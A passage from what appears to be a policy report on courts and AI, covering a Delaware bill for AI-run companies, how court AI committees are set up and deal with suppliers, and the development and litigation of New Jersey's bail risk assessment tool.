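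The vote would give the chief justice little influence in return. The governor's four appointees, the secretary of state and her two appointees hold seven of the ten votes, and the committee needs six to act. The governor also appoints the secretary of state, and the appointed members can be replaced at any time. If those seven agreed, the chief justice could not stop them, but the decision would still come from a committee that includes the chief justice.

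Someone would probably challenge the sandbox law itself. When Delaware amended its corporate law in 2025, a pension fund that held Dropbox shares sued within two weeks, arguing that legislators had taken power from the Court of Chancery (Bloomberg Law, *Dropbox Lawsuit Forces Chancery Court Reckoning*, 2025). The state Supreme Court upheld the amendments within a year (Bloomberg Law, *Turbulent Era in Delaware Ends With Chancery Ailing*, 2026). A refused applicant could argue that the sandbox law unconstitutionally denies it an appeal. A chief justice on the committee would then be asked to rule on how much power the committee has, a more direct conflict than Breyer's in *Booker*.

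The best defence of the seat is Weis's argument about the organised crime commission, because Delaware's Supreme Court has other justices who could take the cases. But no active member of a highest court sat on that commission, and Weis did not say whether a judge should accept such a post.

### Status and objections

On 19 November 2026, the bill was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the General Assembly (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Legislators expect to consider it in January. It needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax and fees.

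The main public objections concern liability and secrecy. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, said in WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* that Delaware had no overall plan for the harm these companies might cause. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about outsourcing liability. Quinn objects to exempting company records from the state's public records law.

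Supporters reply that AI agents already make transactions and that a legal form gives injured people someone to sue. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) point to the capital requirement, the warnings to customers and the power to shut a company down. They present the committee, including the chief justice, as part of this supervision. This supports having a committee, but the protections they list would work just as well without a judge on it.

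Their article also shows why the chief justice should be careful about the other parties involved with the seat. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which builds law and regulation into AI systems and leads the partnership developing the framework for industry. Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what agreements they had. If Norm Ai or one of its customers applied, the committee would be voting on an application from a business partner of the state or from that partner's customer.

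### Changing the sandbox bill

The simplest fix is to remove the chief justice's vote from the bill. The seat could go to someone who represents customers and suppliers, whom the draft leaves out.

Judges could still give the drafters useful advice. For example, the draft presumes that an AI agent intended any consequence that an ordinarily prudent person would reasonably foresee. Judges who decide fraud and breach of contract cases could explain in public comments, before legislators vote, how that presumption would work at trial. If legislators want continuing advice from the courts, they could give a court representative a seat like the four nonvoting ones. The representative would advise only on legal definitions and court procedure and would see no applications.

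If the chief justice keeps the power to appoint a member, Vermont's arrangement is the better model, with an outside lawyer who serves a fixed term and may not pass company records to the court. The legislature should also let companies and the people they harm appeal the committee's decisions. With no judge on the committee, the courts could hear those appeals without first checking which of their own members had voted.

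## Running a court's own AI committee and dealing with suppliers

A chief justice can turn down a seat on a state AI commission, but courts still have to choose software for their own work. Government departments are often parties to lawsuits, so a department that chose the software would be picking the tools judges use to read its own cases. If nobody chooses, judges and clerks find their own tools, as has already happened in many federal courts. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, sent a survey to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, although only 22 percent did so weekly or daily. About a quarter had no official policy on AI in their chambers. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, so these figures are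 rough.

### Who advises and who decides

A court AI committee needs a charter that sets out who advises, who decides and who can withdraw a tool that goes wrong. Court systems have divided these jobs in different ways.

The federal courts' AI Task Force only advises. Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office, set it up in 2025 to identify issues and recommend policies. The Judicial Conference, the federal judges' national policy-making body, approves the judiciary's technology plans, according to U.S. Courts' *Long Range Plan for Information Technology in the Federal Judiciary* (2025). But each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, according to Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

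The task force's interim guidance of July 2025 also leaves the choice of tools to individual courts. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts described it to senators as "general, non-technical suggestions" on using, buying and securing AI. Under the guidance, judges should not delegate decisions to AI, should take extreme care when using it on new legal questions, and should check everything it produces. People who approve the use of AI share responsibility for the resulting work.

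New York is far more centralised, with one policy and one list of approved products for the whole state court system. California falls between the two. Its AI task force wrote a model policy in February 2025 and planned a statewide rule for that September, according to California Courts (2025). The state's Judicial Council then told the 58 superior courts, which are trial courts, to write their own policies. Under the model policy, users must check AI's work for errors and bias, and material for the public needs a label if AI produced a substantial part of it.

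The Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member standing committee on 24 November. The committee will study risks, recommend safeguards and training, and report regularly to the court. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, guides senior judges who work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI. A central steering group assesses each new tool.

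| Court system | Who advises | Who decides | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | AI Task Force of judges and court staff | Each court, within national policy | A summary of the guidance, in a letter to senators |
| New York | Committee of more than 40 | Court leaders adopt the policy; the technology division approves products | The policy, the approved products and the members' names |
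| California | AI task force | The Judicial Council requires policies; each trial court writes one | The model policy |
| Illinois | Standing committee of 18 | State Supreme Court | The committee's duties and members |
| England and Wales | Steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI | The same group assesses tools before use | The position statement and guidance for judges |

One advantage of local choice is that if a federal district buys a tool and a defendant challenges it, a judge from another district can hear the case without the institutional conflict. In New York, one list covers every court, so any state judge who hears such a challenge works under the same policy. But a small court choosing its own tools may have nobody who can test software. Rodriguez told Law360 that courts had been "woefully deficient" in vetting AI for judges.

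New York tries to combine central control with judicial discretion by checking products centrally and letting judges restrict them. But the technology division checks only technical safety, so no central body has to decide whether a product suits a particular task, such as summarising the evidence in a custody dispute. The committee's subcommittee on bias warned about "function creep", in which a tool approved for a narrow clerical job gradually starts to affect decisions. The technology division is also not fully separate from the committee, because three of its officials sit on the subcommittee that drafted the policy.

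The English steering group has a broader job. It will assess legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can go ahead, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Its weakness is its choice of chair. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reported that the lead judge for AI in October was Sir Colin Birss, who was about to become Master of the Rolls, the judge who presides over civil appeals. If he keeps both jobs and a litigant challenges a tool the group has cleared, another appeal judge could hear the case but would be reviewing a decision by the head of their own court. Illinois avoids this by having a retired judge, Jeffrey Goffinet, as chair.

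### Choosing members

A court's own committee also needs members who represent the people its tools affect. New York's includes the Manhattan district attorney, a legal aid lawyer, the president of the state trial lawyers' association and two legislators. It also includes the state attorney general, whose office may have to defend the court system's choices if someone sues.

Illinois's committee is less balanced. Ten of its members, including Goffinet, are sitting judges. The others include a court clerk, a law firm partner, an adjunct law professor and three people from companies. No member is listed as working for a public defender, a prosecutor or a legal aid group. The terms are better designed. Six members' terms end each year from 2027 to 2029, so the Supreme Court cannot easily replace the whole committee after one unwelcome report. New York's members have two-year terms and no protection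 from removal.

The federal task force draws all its members from inside the courts, which keeps out suppliers but also excludes the lawyers and litigants who would notice a tool's mistakes. Since 2020, the federal courts have taken advice on PACER, their public database of court records, from 12 regular users, including people from the legal sector, the media, universities and government agencies. According to U.S. Courts, their recommendations led to improvements in PACER's search tool and a page for people without lawyers. The Administrative Office studies each recommendation and decides what to do with it. A similar group for AI could include defence lawyers and court users without giving anyone a vote on purchases.

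### Supplier staff as members

The three company members in Illinois are Ashish Prasad, general counsel of HaystackID, which handles electronic evidence for lawyers; Dev Thain, who manages academic partnerships at Spellbook, which sells AI for drafting contracts; and Samuel Oh, chief executive of Concorda. They will help recommend safeguards that could affect what their employers or competitors can sell to courts. The court announced no special conflict-of-interest rules for them, although its general rules may apply.

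New York's committee includes Bruce Jackson, an associate general counsel at Microsoft, and four of the six products on the first approved list are Microsoft's. This overlap doesn't show that Jackson influenced the list. The technology division chose the products, the courts already had a Microsoft package, and he sat on the bias subcommittee, not the one that followed the product trials. Even so, a supplier that failed to get onto the list would cite his seat on the committee.

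A bill in Congress takes the opposite approach. The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026) would create the 15-member task force on speech software described earlier. Its 11 members from outside the federal government could not work for, contract with, represent or accept pay from any company that develops or sells AI. But the bill reserves one of those seats for a member of a professional association that specialises in making the official court record, such as a court reporters' association, whose members could lose work to speech software. The director of the National Institute of Justice, part of the Justice Department, would pick all 15 members, although the department's lawyers appear in federal courts every day.

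Those who want industry members on the committee reply that it won't understand what it is buying without them. This is a serious objection, given Rodriguez's view that courts vet AI badly. People who build these products know how they fail, what an update can break and which contract terms a company will accept. A committee of judges and court managers could easily miss these things or believe whatever a salesperson tells them.

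But a committee can get this knowledge without giving suppliers a vote. New York's committee heard from outside experts and watched companies demonstrate their products. One of its members, Maura Grossman, is a research professor and runs a law practice. The Senate bill would require every task force member to have expertise in court records or the technology behind them, but would bar people with ties to AI companies. Some independent experts, however, depend on company funding for their research, and a specialist in electronic evidence may know little about bail tools.

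The best compromise is probably to let company staff answer questions in sessions with published minutes, but keep them out of votes, drafting and any discussion of purchases. If a court still wants them as full members, it should bar their employers from bidding while they serve and for a year or two afterwards. The ban would cost a large supplier far more than a small one, so Microsoft might well prefer to give up the seat.

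### Research partnerships, training and shares

Suppliers can also influence courts without joining a committee. The National Center for State Courts formed its AI policy consortium with the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of the company that sells the legal research service Westlaw. New York's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the center's materials, including those from the consortium, especially valuable.

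New York nevertheless turned down a Thomson Reuters product, at least temporarily. In 2024 nearly 100 judges, lawyers and librarians in its courts tried four AI research services, and a majority supported buying those from Westlaw and its main rival, Lexis. The technology division then found that the Lexis product met the state's security standards and the Westlaw product did not, because it ran outside a secure government network. Thomson Reuters expected to fix this around the end of 2025. Because the security standards were written down, goodwill towards a supplier could have little effect on the decision. The consortium is more likely to influence courts earlier, when they decide what a good AI policy should contain and which questions to ask every company.

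Suppliers can also fill a gap in training. In the federal survey, 45.5 percent of judges said their court administrators had offered no AI training, and another 15.7 percent weren't sure. Everlaw, which sells AI software for litigation, invited three judges to speak at its 2026 conference. Pemberton's write-up for the company's website, *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (2026), includes the heading "Practical Chambers Guardrails Outperform Blanket Bans". The judges may well believe this, and New York's committee rejected bans on lawyers' use of AI for its own reasons, but Everlaw profits if more judges agree.

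Judges have alternatives to suppliers' training. The National Center for State Courts offers them a free course, and Rodriguez and two other judges founded a consortium in early 2026 that about 350 judges had joined by June. A court that does accept a supplier's training can publish who paid for it and exclude any company bidding for a contract at the time.

A judge may also own shares in a supplier. Federal judges must withdraw from a case if they own stock in one of the parties, and a court AI committee should apply the same rule to its votes on products.

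### Judging a company whose products courts use

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* shows why these ties matter in court. Ross, a start-up, built an AI legal search tool using Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of legal points. Thomson Reuters sued for copyright infringement. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's main defence, fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, where Bibas normally sits, and the court heard argument in December 2025.

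Judges who do their research on Westlaw had to decide whether a competitor, Ross, could build on it. Being a customer can't disqualify a judge, because nearly every American judge uses Westlaw or Lexis. In the federal survey, judges were also more likely to use AI from legal research companies than general products such as ChatGPT. But a judge who had negotiated the court's Westlaw contract would have formed a view of Thomson Reuters in meetings that Ross did not attend. Courts can avoid this by leaving negotiations to staff.

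### Approving a purchase

A committee can only review the purchases it hears about, and ordinary purchasing rules may not bring AI to its attention. In August 2026 U.S. Courts raised a limit in the federal judiciary's procurement manual from $10,000 to $15,000. Up to that amount, a court ordering from certain contracts shared by several suppliers doesn't have to give all of them a chance to compete. A court buying an AI research tool for 40 people at $30 a month each would spend $14,400 a year, so it could go straight to one supplier.

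The charter should require review according to what a tool will do, because price is a poor guide to how much it affects the parties. A free chatbot that summarises affidavits could do more harm to a litigant than a $300,000 payroll system. New York's first approved list included the free version of ChatGPT, although staff may not enter court documents or confidential information into it. The committee should review any tool that summarises evidence, translates testimony, produces the official record or scores a person, whatever it costs. The same should apply when a supplier adds AI to software the court already has, which happens regularly according to New York's policy.

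Review by judges matters even more when the executive branch is buying. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts in England and Wales, is exploring AI for transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation, according to its published plan (HMCTS, 2026). The Ministry of Justice also plans to test assistants that would analyse case material for Crown Court judges and identify cases ready for trial, according to a separate Scottish Legal News article. The Crown Court tries serious crimes, so one part of the government would be supplying software that analyses another part's evidence. When asked about safeguards, a justice minister pointed to the judiciary's own procedures, according to *Courts* (2025), Parallel Parliament's record of parliamentary questions. The steering group is best placed to apply those procedures, and it needs the power to refuse a tool that the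 ministry has already paid for.

### Contract terms that protect later litigants

A defendant who challenges a tool was not present when the court negotiated the contract. Whatever the court gave away then, the defendant may be unable to get back. A court should ask for at least these terms:

1. The supplier explains in writing what the tool is for, what data the developers used, how they tested it and how often it made mistakes. The court may give these documents to the parties.
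2. The court may test the tool and publish the results. An expert for any party whose case the tool affected may test it too.
3. The system keeps a log of each use, with the input, the output, the software version and any changes the tool made to a document.
4. The supplier gives notice before it changes the underlying model or adds an AI feature, and the court may refuse the change or switch the feature off.
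5. The supplier does not train its models on court data, and it returns the data when the contract ends.
6. The supplier may not use trade secrecy to keep information from a party. If the information is sensitive, a judge can order the party's expert to keep it confidential.
7. These duties continue until every case in which the court used the tool is over, including appeals.
8. The supplier does not use the court's name or its judges in advertising.

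The sixth term matters most, because defendants could not check their COMPAS scores when the way the system weighed its inputs was secret. Suppliers will object that competitors could copy their work if it reaches an opposing expert. But courts already protect trade secrets in business disputes with orders that limit who may see them, and the same orders would work here.

Deciding what to log and who may see it is harder. The Senate bill would have its task force consider whether court records should show which speech tool and version produced them and what the tool changed. This information would help a party who thinks the software misheard a witness. But a log of a judge's questions to a research tool could reveal the judge's thinking before a decision, which courts normally keep private. A court could give parties the logs for tools that create or change something in the case, such as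 a transcript, translation or risk score, and keep chambers research logs confidential unless someone shows a specific error in the ruling.

Continuing duties matter because court software can outlast the company that supplied it. The federal courts have used the same jury management system for over 20 years, under a contract that expires in 2027. Ross Intelligence had stopped operating by early 2021, while its lawsuit was still at an early stage. If a court had relied on Ross's software, a prisoner appealing later would have had no company to ask for documents. The court should therefore keep its own copies of the documents and logs, and of the software where possible.

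Some protections depend on how the system runs. According to Rose, approved tools in England and Wales must keep data in the UK and have no web access. Blocking web access has a legal benefit as well as a security one, because a tool that can search the web might add facts from outside the case to a summary.

A single trial court will struggle to get all these terms from a company the size of Microsoft. New York received Copilot Chat as part of software it already had, which probably left little to negotiate. State court systems that buy together would have more bargaining power. New Jersey's courts have gone further and created their own AI system, which gives them more control over documents and testing but also makes them the developer. A defendant who challenges that system in state court would be asking judges to rule on their own institution's product, while a New York defendant could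 at least direct the complaint at an outside company.

### Testing before wider use

A pilot should measure whether the tool makes mistakes, but courts often ask mainly whether people like it. In a survey at the end of New York's trial of research services, participants thought the time they saved would probably outweigh the time spent on corrections. Over 200 people then tried Copilot Chat for two months, and the great majority of feedback was positive. These results are useful, but they leave out mistakes that users missed, such as a false citation that a lawyer didn't notice.

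In 2024, Stanford researchers tested products from the same two research companies by asking questions and checking the answers. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence cites the results in its report. The Lexis product gave accurate answers 65 percent of the time and false or wrongly sourced ones 17 percent of the time. Westlaw's figures were 42 percent and 33 percent. Both products have probably changed since then, so the figures are a poor guide to current versions, but they show how much the New York survey could not detect. New York's policy sensibly requires users to verify what these services produce.

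A court can run a similar check on its own documents. If staff compare 100 randomly chosen summaries with the originals and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, which would mean 300 bad summaries a year in a court that produces 10,000. As a rule of thumb, after *n* checks without an error, a court can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. Staff would therefore need about 300 checks with no serious errors to be confident that the rate is below 1 percent, and they should include difficult material such as handwritten forms and witnesses with strong accents.

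The English pilots covered tasks including transcription, summaries, redaction, chronologies and document analysis, and tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. Measuring the checking is especially helpful, because a summary that a judge must check line by line may save no time. New York plans a pilot in Nassau County Family Court, where AI would help people without lawyers fill in intake forms. A satisfaction survey would be particularly weak evidence there, since these users may not know that a form is wrong until a judge rejects it.

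Before the pilot starts, the committee should write down the error rate at which it would reject the tool. Otherwise its members may lower their standards after months of work. The supplier can train the users, but court staff or outside researchers should choose the test material and mark the results.

### Monitoring, and two erroneous federal orders

In 2025, federal judges Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued orders with factual errors in unrelated cases after their staff used AI to draft the orders. The errors included misidentified people and misquoted state law, according to *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026). Both judges later said the drafts had skipped their chambers' normal review.

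Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors. The judiciary issued its interim guidance only after both judges had issued their orders, but earlier guidance might not have prevented the errors, because staff in both chambers bypassed an existing review process. A list of approved tools would not necessarily have helped either, since an approved tool can also invent a quotation. A stronger safeguard would be a step that staff can't skip, such as a signed checklist confirming that a person has compared every quotation with its source before the clerk's office enters the order.

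Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, then wrote to both judges on 6 October 2025, and 15 days later the Administrative Office sent him their replies. According to FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*, the judges admitted that their clerks had used AI and described steps to prevent a repeat. The inquiry also produced the public summary of the interim guidance. It worked well as oversight in that it quickly obtained facts the courts had not published.

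Senate inquiries are still a poor substitute for monitoring. A senator can ask about two embarrassing orders after reporters have written about them, but cannot find errors nobody noticed. Regular inquiries into individual rulings could also put pressure on judges, particularly if senators chose cases whose outcomes they disliked. The Administrative Office told Grassley that it does not systematically track national figures on how often judges act against lawyers or parties over filings that may involve AI. Misuse of AI has since been a leading topic at a major meeting of judiciary leaders, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

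State courts have gaps too. New York's AI policy took effect before the court system had a way to monitor how its staff use AI. In December 2025, the state's committee said it would consider over the coming year whether the court system could and should do so. The policy does require training for all judges, although a consultant at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 in June 2026 that he knew of no state court system that required this. California's Judicial Council offers no AI training, and only some of the state's trial courts, such as those in San Francisco and Santa Clara, require it.

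Courts can monitor AI without reading judges' prompts by requiring chambers to report each AI-related error that reaches an order or an official record, along with the tool, its version and the correction. Guidance in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) already directs judges in England and Wales to report accidental disclosures of private information as data incidents, and AI errors could be reported the same way. As a further check, New York's bias subcommittee suggested that staff review cases where people override a tool's recommendation or where outputs diverge. The reports are useful only if somebody can suspend the tool while staff investigate, and the charter should name that person.

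### What a court should publish

A litigant can't object to a tool without knowing that the court used it. New York publishes its policy, the approved products and its committee's membership. Its report also explained why Westlaw's product failed the security check. The English judiciary publishes its guidance and position statement. The federal judiciary declined to give FedScoop a copy of its interim guidance.

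Courts have good reasons to keep some details private, such as those that would help a hacker, but those reasons are weak for a document that the judiciary itself called general and non-technical. Publishing it would also have let lawyers check whether the new safeguards in the Neals and Wingate chambers matched it.

At a minimum, a court should publish its AI committee's charter, the members' outside jobs and interests, the approved tools with their versions and permitted tasks, the pilot results, the error reports with parties' names removed, and the contract terms on testing and secrecy. It should also publish its reasons for rejecting a tool, as New York did with Westlaw, because rejected suppliers and suspicious defendants will want to know whether the court applied the same standard to everyone.

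## Adopting, revising and reviewing a bail tool

New Jersey's judiciary has been involved in every stage of the state's bail reform. The chief justice chaired the committee that proposed it. Court employees run the risk-assessment tool, and the state Supreme Court approves the framework that turns its scores into recommendations. The same justices hear appeals about both. Courts in Kentucky and California also supported risk-based release, with quite different results.

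### The committee report and the statute

Before 2017, New Jersey's constitution gave defendants a right to bail, so release could depend on a defendant's money rather than on how dangerous he was. The researcher Marie VanNostrand found that on a single day in October 2012, 38.5 percent of inmates in the state's county jails were there only because they could not meet the terms of their bail. About 800 people could have left for $500 or less.

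*Hobbs Lecture* (Rabner, 2020) describes how the judiciary took up her findings. Governor Chris Christie had asked in 2012 for power to detain high-risk defendants, but the legislature had not responded. In June 2013 the judiciary announced a committee of more than thirty people from all three branches of government, chaired by Chief Justice Stuart Rabner. It included prosecutors, defence lawyers, legislative staff and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and Rabner persuaded the acting attorney general and the public defender to attend in person. In March 2014 the members agreed almost unanimously on 27 recommendations. The main ones were to replace money bail with a risk-based system and to amend the constitution so that judges could hold high-risk defendants without bail.

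Legislators asked the judiciary for comments on their drafts and passed the Criminal Justice Reform Act that August. Voters approved the constitutional amendment in November by 61.8 to 38.2 percent. Under the act, a judge must presume that a defendant can be released unless the charge is murder or carries a life sentence. To overcome that presumption, a prosecutor must ask for detention and prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Statewide Pretrial Services Program; risk assessment instrument* (2014) put the courts' administrative director in charge of a new Pretrial Services Program, whose staff score defendants.

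The judiciary's main contribution at this stage was to bring opponents together. A governor who wanted more detention and a civil liberties group that wanted less could each get something from the package, and the committee asked legislators not to split up the bail proposals. But the attorney general and the public defender, whose offices would argue most of the later cases, had also helped to design the system, so neither had much reason to object in court to the chief justice's part in designing it.

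### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Arnold Foundation paid the full cost of developing the Public Safety Assessment, and the judiciary gave the foundation data from tens of thousands of New Jersey cases. The tool uses nine facts: the defendant's age, whether the charge is violent, any pending charge, earlier minor, serious and violent convictions (counted separately), missed court dates in the past two years, missed court dates before that, and any earlier sentence of 14 days or more in jail or prison. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime, and flags a raised risk of violence.

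The foundation's published formula gives each fact a number of points. *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), a New Jersey Supreme Court case, shows how much one fact can matter. Police arrested Mercedes in August 2017 over a July shooting and heroin they found in the car he was driving. Court staff scored the two sets of charges separately, and the points for new crime work out as follows.

| Fact | Points available | Shooting charges | Drug charges |
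|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Earlier minor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier serious conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1, or 2 for three or more | 1 | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1, or 2 for two or more | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier sentence of 14 days or more | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 9 |
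| Score | | 4 | 6 |

The formula turns a total of 5 or 6 points into a score of 4, and 9 or more into a 6. (The opinion does not mention an earlier jail sentence, but the scores it reports are possible only if Mercedes had served one.) The two columns differ because staff mistakenly treated the shooting as a charge already pending when he allegedly committed the drug offences, although he had never been arrested or released on it. This added three points and raised his score from 4 to 6, the top of the scale.

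The decision framework then combines the scores with the current charge. As revised in 2022, it first checks for murder and other charges that can bring a life sentence, then for certain gun crimes. A score of 6 on either scale leads to a recommendation against release, as does a violence flag combined with a violent charge. Some charges, such as first-degree robbery, carjacking and escape, lead to the same recommendation whatever the scores. For the remaining defendants, a grid matches the two scores to a level of supervision, from text-message reminders to home detention, and some charges raise that level by a step.

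Most of the framework's severity therefore comes from decisions about charges, which no validation study can settle. The judiciary's 2017 report, which the New Jersey Supreme Court quoted, says the framework reflects the risk "the criminal justice system is willing to tolerate" for certain types of crime. The justices approved that level of tolerance after consulting court administrators and VanNostrand, whose jail study had helped start the reform. The legislature had already addressed the same question when it limited the presumption of detention to murder and crimes punishable by life imprisonment, and the framework went further.

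### The March 2017 memorandum

The first dispute arose within weeks. C.W., aged 20, was charged with attempting to sexually assault an eleven-year-old girl who lived about 100 feet from him. He scored 1 for risk of missing court and 2 for risk of new crime. The tool does not count juvenile records, so the scores did not reflect a similar offence he had committed as a boy or his three-year sentence to juvenile detention. The recommendation was "Release Not Recommended. If Released, Weekly Reporting + HD/EM" (home detention and electronic monitoring). The trial judge released him on strict conditions without explaining why he had not followed the recommendation against release.

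The state applied to appeal on 31 January 2017. On 2 March, the acting administrative director of the courts issued a memorandum that ended the two-part wording. It explained that the old wording had meant detention was preferred, with strict conditions as a fallback if the judge refused to detain the defendant. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. C.W* (2017), decided on 21 March, relied on the memorandum. The judges suspected that the trial court had read the two parts as equal options, and they sent the case back for it to reconsider in light of the memorandum. In the meantime, C.W. stayed at home under the existing conditions.

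In effect, the courts' administrator had told judges in an ongoing dispute how to read the courts' own form, and the reading favoured the prosecution. That reading was probably right, since the Supreme Court's 2016 rule on detention hearings had already described the two-part wording as a recommendation against release. Still, an agency that explains its own form during litigation can normally expect the other side to question the explanation, and this one came from inside the court system.

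More troublingly, the same opinion shows that three appeals judges could not establish how a recommendation from their own court system came about. The defence and the ACLU said that a sexual assault charge automatically triggered a recommendation to detain, whatever the scores. Neither the prosecutor nor the state's lawyer could say whether this was true. The ACLU had supplied some training slides by the tool's developers, but the judges decided that they did not have enough information to settle the question. The framework's steps, which the judiciary later published, show that the defence was broadly right about charges of this kind.

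The panel ruled against the state on one point, holding that a recommendation to detain creates no presumption that the defendant must overcome, though a judge may rely on it as evidence. The opinion records no request for recusal, and nothing in it suggests that the three judges had written the rule or the form.

### Robinson and the discovery rule

The New Jersey Supreme Court first considered the act in *State v. Habeeb Robinson*, decided on 10 May 2017. Prosecutors wanted to detain Robinson on a murder charge and relied on an affidavit that described two eyewitnesses. The trial judge ordered them to hand over the witnesses' statements, the photographs used to identify him, any police incident report and a surveillance video.

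The justices had written the rule on how much evidence defendants should see before a detention hearing, settling on their own compromise after a committee of judges and lawyers divided sharply over the question. In Robinson's case, the Court decided that the rule covered the reports and photographs but not the video. It then rewrote the rule to make it clearer and held that both versions satisfied the state and federal constitutions. To support its reading on video, the Court recalled that, when it adopted the rule, it had unanimously rejected a proposal to disclose videos, so the justices were in effect giving evidence about what they had meant.

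The Court was mainly defending its own work, although Robinson got most of the material he wanted and the rule is more generous than its federal equivalent. Justice Barry Albin, joined by Justice Jaynee LaVecchia, objected that a defendant could now see a written summary of a video but not the video. He also warned that prosecutors would have a reason to put information in the incident report, because the duty to disclose supporting material did not extend to that report. Both justices had been on the Court when it rejected the video proposal the year before, so helping to write the rule had not committed them to defending it.

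All seven justices sat, and the Court's official summary mentions no request for recusal. Rabner wrote the majority opinion. Every lawyer in the case would have known that he had chaired the 2013 committee, and the public defender, who personally argued for Robinson, had attended its meetings. But the opinion's history of the reform describes the committee and its members without mentioning that he was its chair.

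### A change to the framework, outside any case

Also in May 2017, the justices approved a stricter framework. According to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes*, 13 weapons charges would lead to a recommendation against release, and eight others to closer supervision. So would any new charge against a defendant who already had cases pending from two earlier releases. The courts' administrative office proposed the changes after talking with the attorney general and the public defender, and after an analysis by the Arnold Foundation. Glenn Grant, the acting administrative director, cited data and the "legitimate concerns" of people in the criminal justice system.

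A court that runs its own tool has the advantage of being able to change it without waiting for a new contract or a lawsuit, as this court did when it revised the framework after five months. However, the justices decided without hearing from any defendant. In May they approved a policy about people charged with certain gun crimes, and in July police charged Mercedes with one of those crimes. A judge may hold a view on an issue, as the ethics committees use the term, and still hear a matter that raises it. But here the recommendation that the trial judge received already included the justices' view.

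### The rule the Court rewrote

The hardest test was the case of Hassan Travis, whom police charged with an armed robbery in Newark. The tool gave him the lowest score, 1, on both scales. He was 23 and employed, had no convictions and had turned himself in. Because the charge was first-degree robbery, the framework recommended against release. At the time, a court rule allowed the trial judge to treat that recommendation as prima facie evidence, which was enough to justify detention unless something outweighed it. The judge detained him, partly because of the recommendation.

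A majority of the committee that drafted the prima facie rule wanted more crimes to carry a presumption of detention, to save court time. The statute did not provide for that, so the majority proposed the rule instead, over the objections of the public defender and the ACLU, and the Supreme Court adopted it. Travis argued that the tool and the rule together did what the legislature had declined to do. A robbery charge produced a recommendation, which counted as proof and removed the presumption of release.

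Travis pleaded guilty to a lesser robbery charge before the Court ruled, which made his appeal moot. The New Jersey Supreme Court decided the question anyway, in May 2018, because it would keep arising and defendants' cases might keep ending before the Court could rule. It held that a recommendation based only on the charge cannot justify detention unless the statute presumes detention for that charge. It then deleted the prima facie language and told judges to consider the factors in the statute. The state had asked that any change go through normal rulemaking, but the justices made the change immediately. They also let people already in jail request a new hearing if a judge had detained them solely because of such a recommendation.

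The justices corrected their own rule, though they described the change as a clarification. They said the old wording could be misread and created tension with the statute, but they did not say it had been unlawful. Trial judges had worked under it for 16 months. In 2017, they held 14,016 detention hearings and granted 8,043 of the motions. The Court reported that judges generally gave several reasons for detention and did not rely heavily on the rule, but it did not say how many had relied on it alone.

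In Mercedes's half of the case, the trial judge had doubted that the shooting should count as a pending charge, and the justices agreed with him. They noted that he and the lawyers may never have had the tool's definition of "pending charge", which court administrators later posted on the judiciary's website. The justices nevertheless sent the release decision back for reconsideration, partly because the judge had given little weight to Mercedes's nine missed court dates, and kept Mercedes in custody in the meantime.

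The Court did not review the framework. In a separate opinion, Albin pointed out that the framework still recommended detention for first-degree robbery, although the statute presumed release. A judge who released such a defendant still had to explain why. Albin hoped that the Court would deal with this "through its administrative process", but four years later first-degree robbery was still on the list of charges for which the framework recommended detention. The case shows the clearest drawback of combining the roles. The ACLU had questioned the framework's validity in a contested case, and the question went back to the institution that had written the framework, where no party could insist on an answer.

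All seven justices sat again, and the opinion records no request for recusal. A party who objected to judges reviewing rules they had adopted would have been objecting to almost the entire Court. The public defender and the ACLU may also have judged, correctly, that these justices would be willing to change the rule.

### The legislature's reply

In June 2022 the governor signed a law requiring Pretrial Services to recommend against release for defendants charged with certain gun crimes, according to *Criminal Justice Reform*, a directive to the state's judges (Grant, 2022). A judge who finds probable cause may again treat this recommendation as prima facie evidence, but the prosecution must still prove the need for detention by clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court amended its rule and framework to match within about five weeks.

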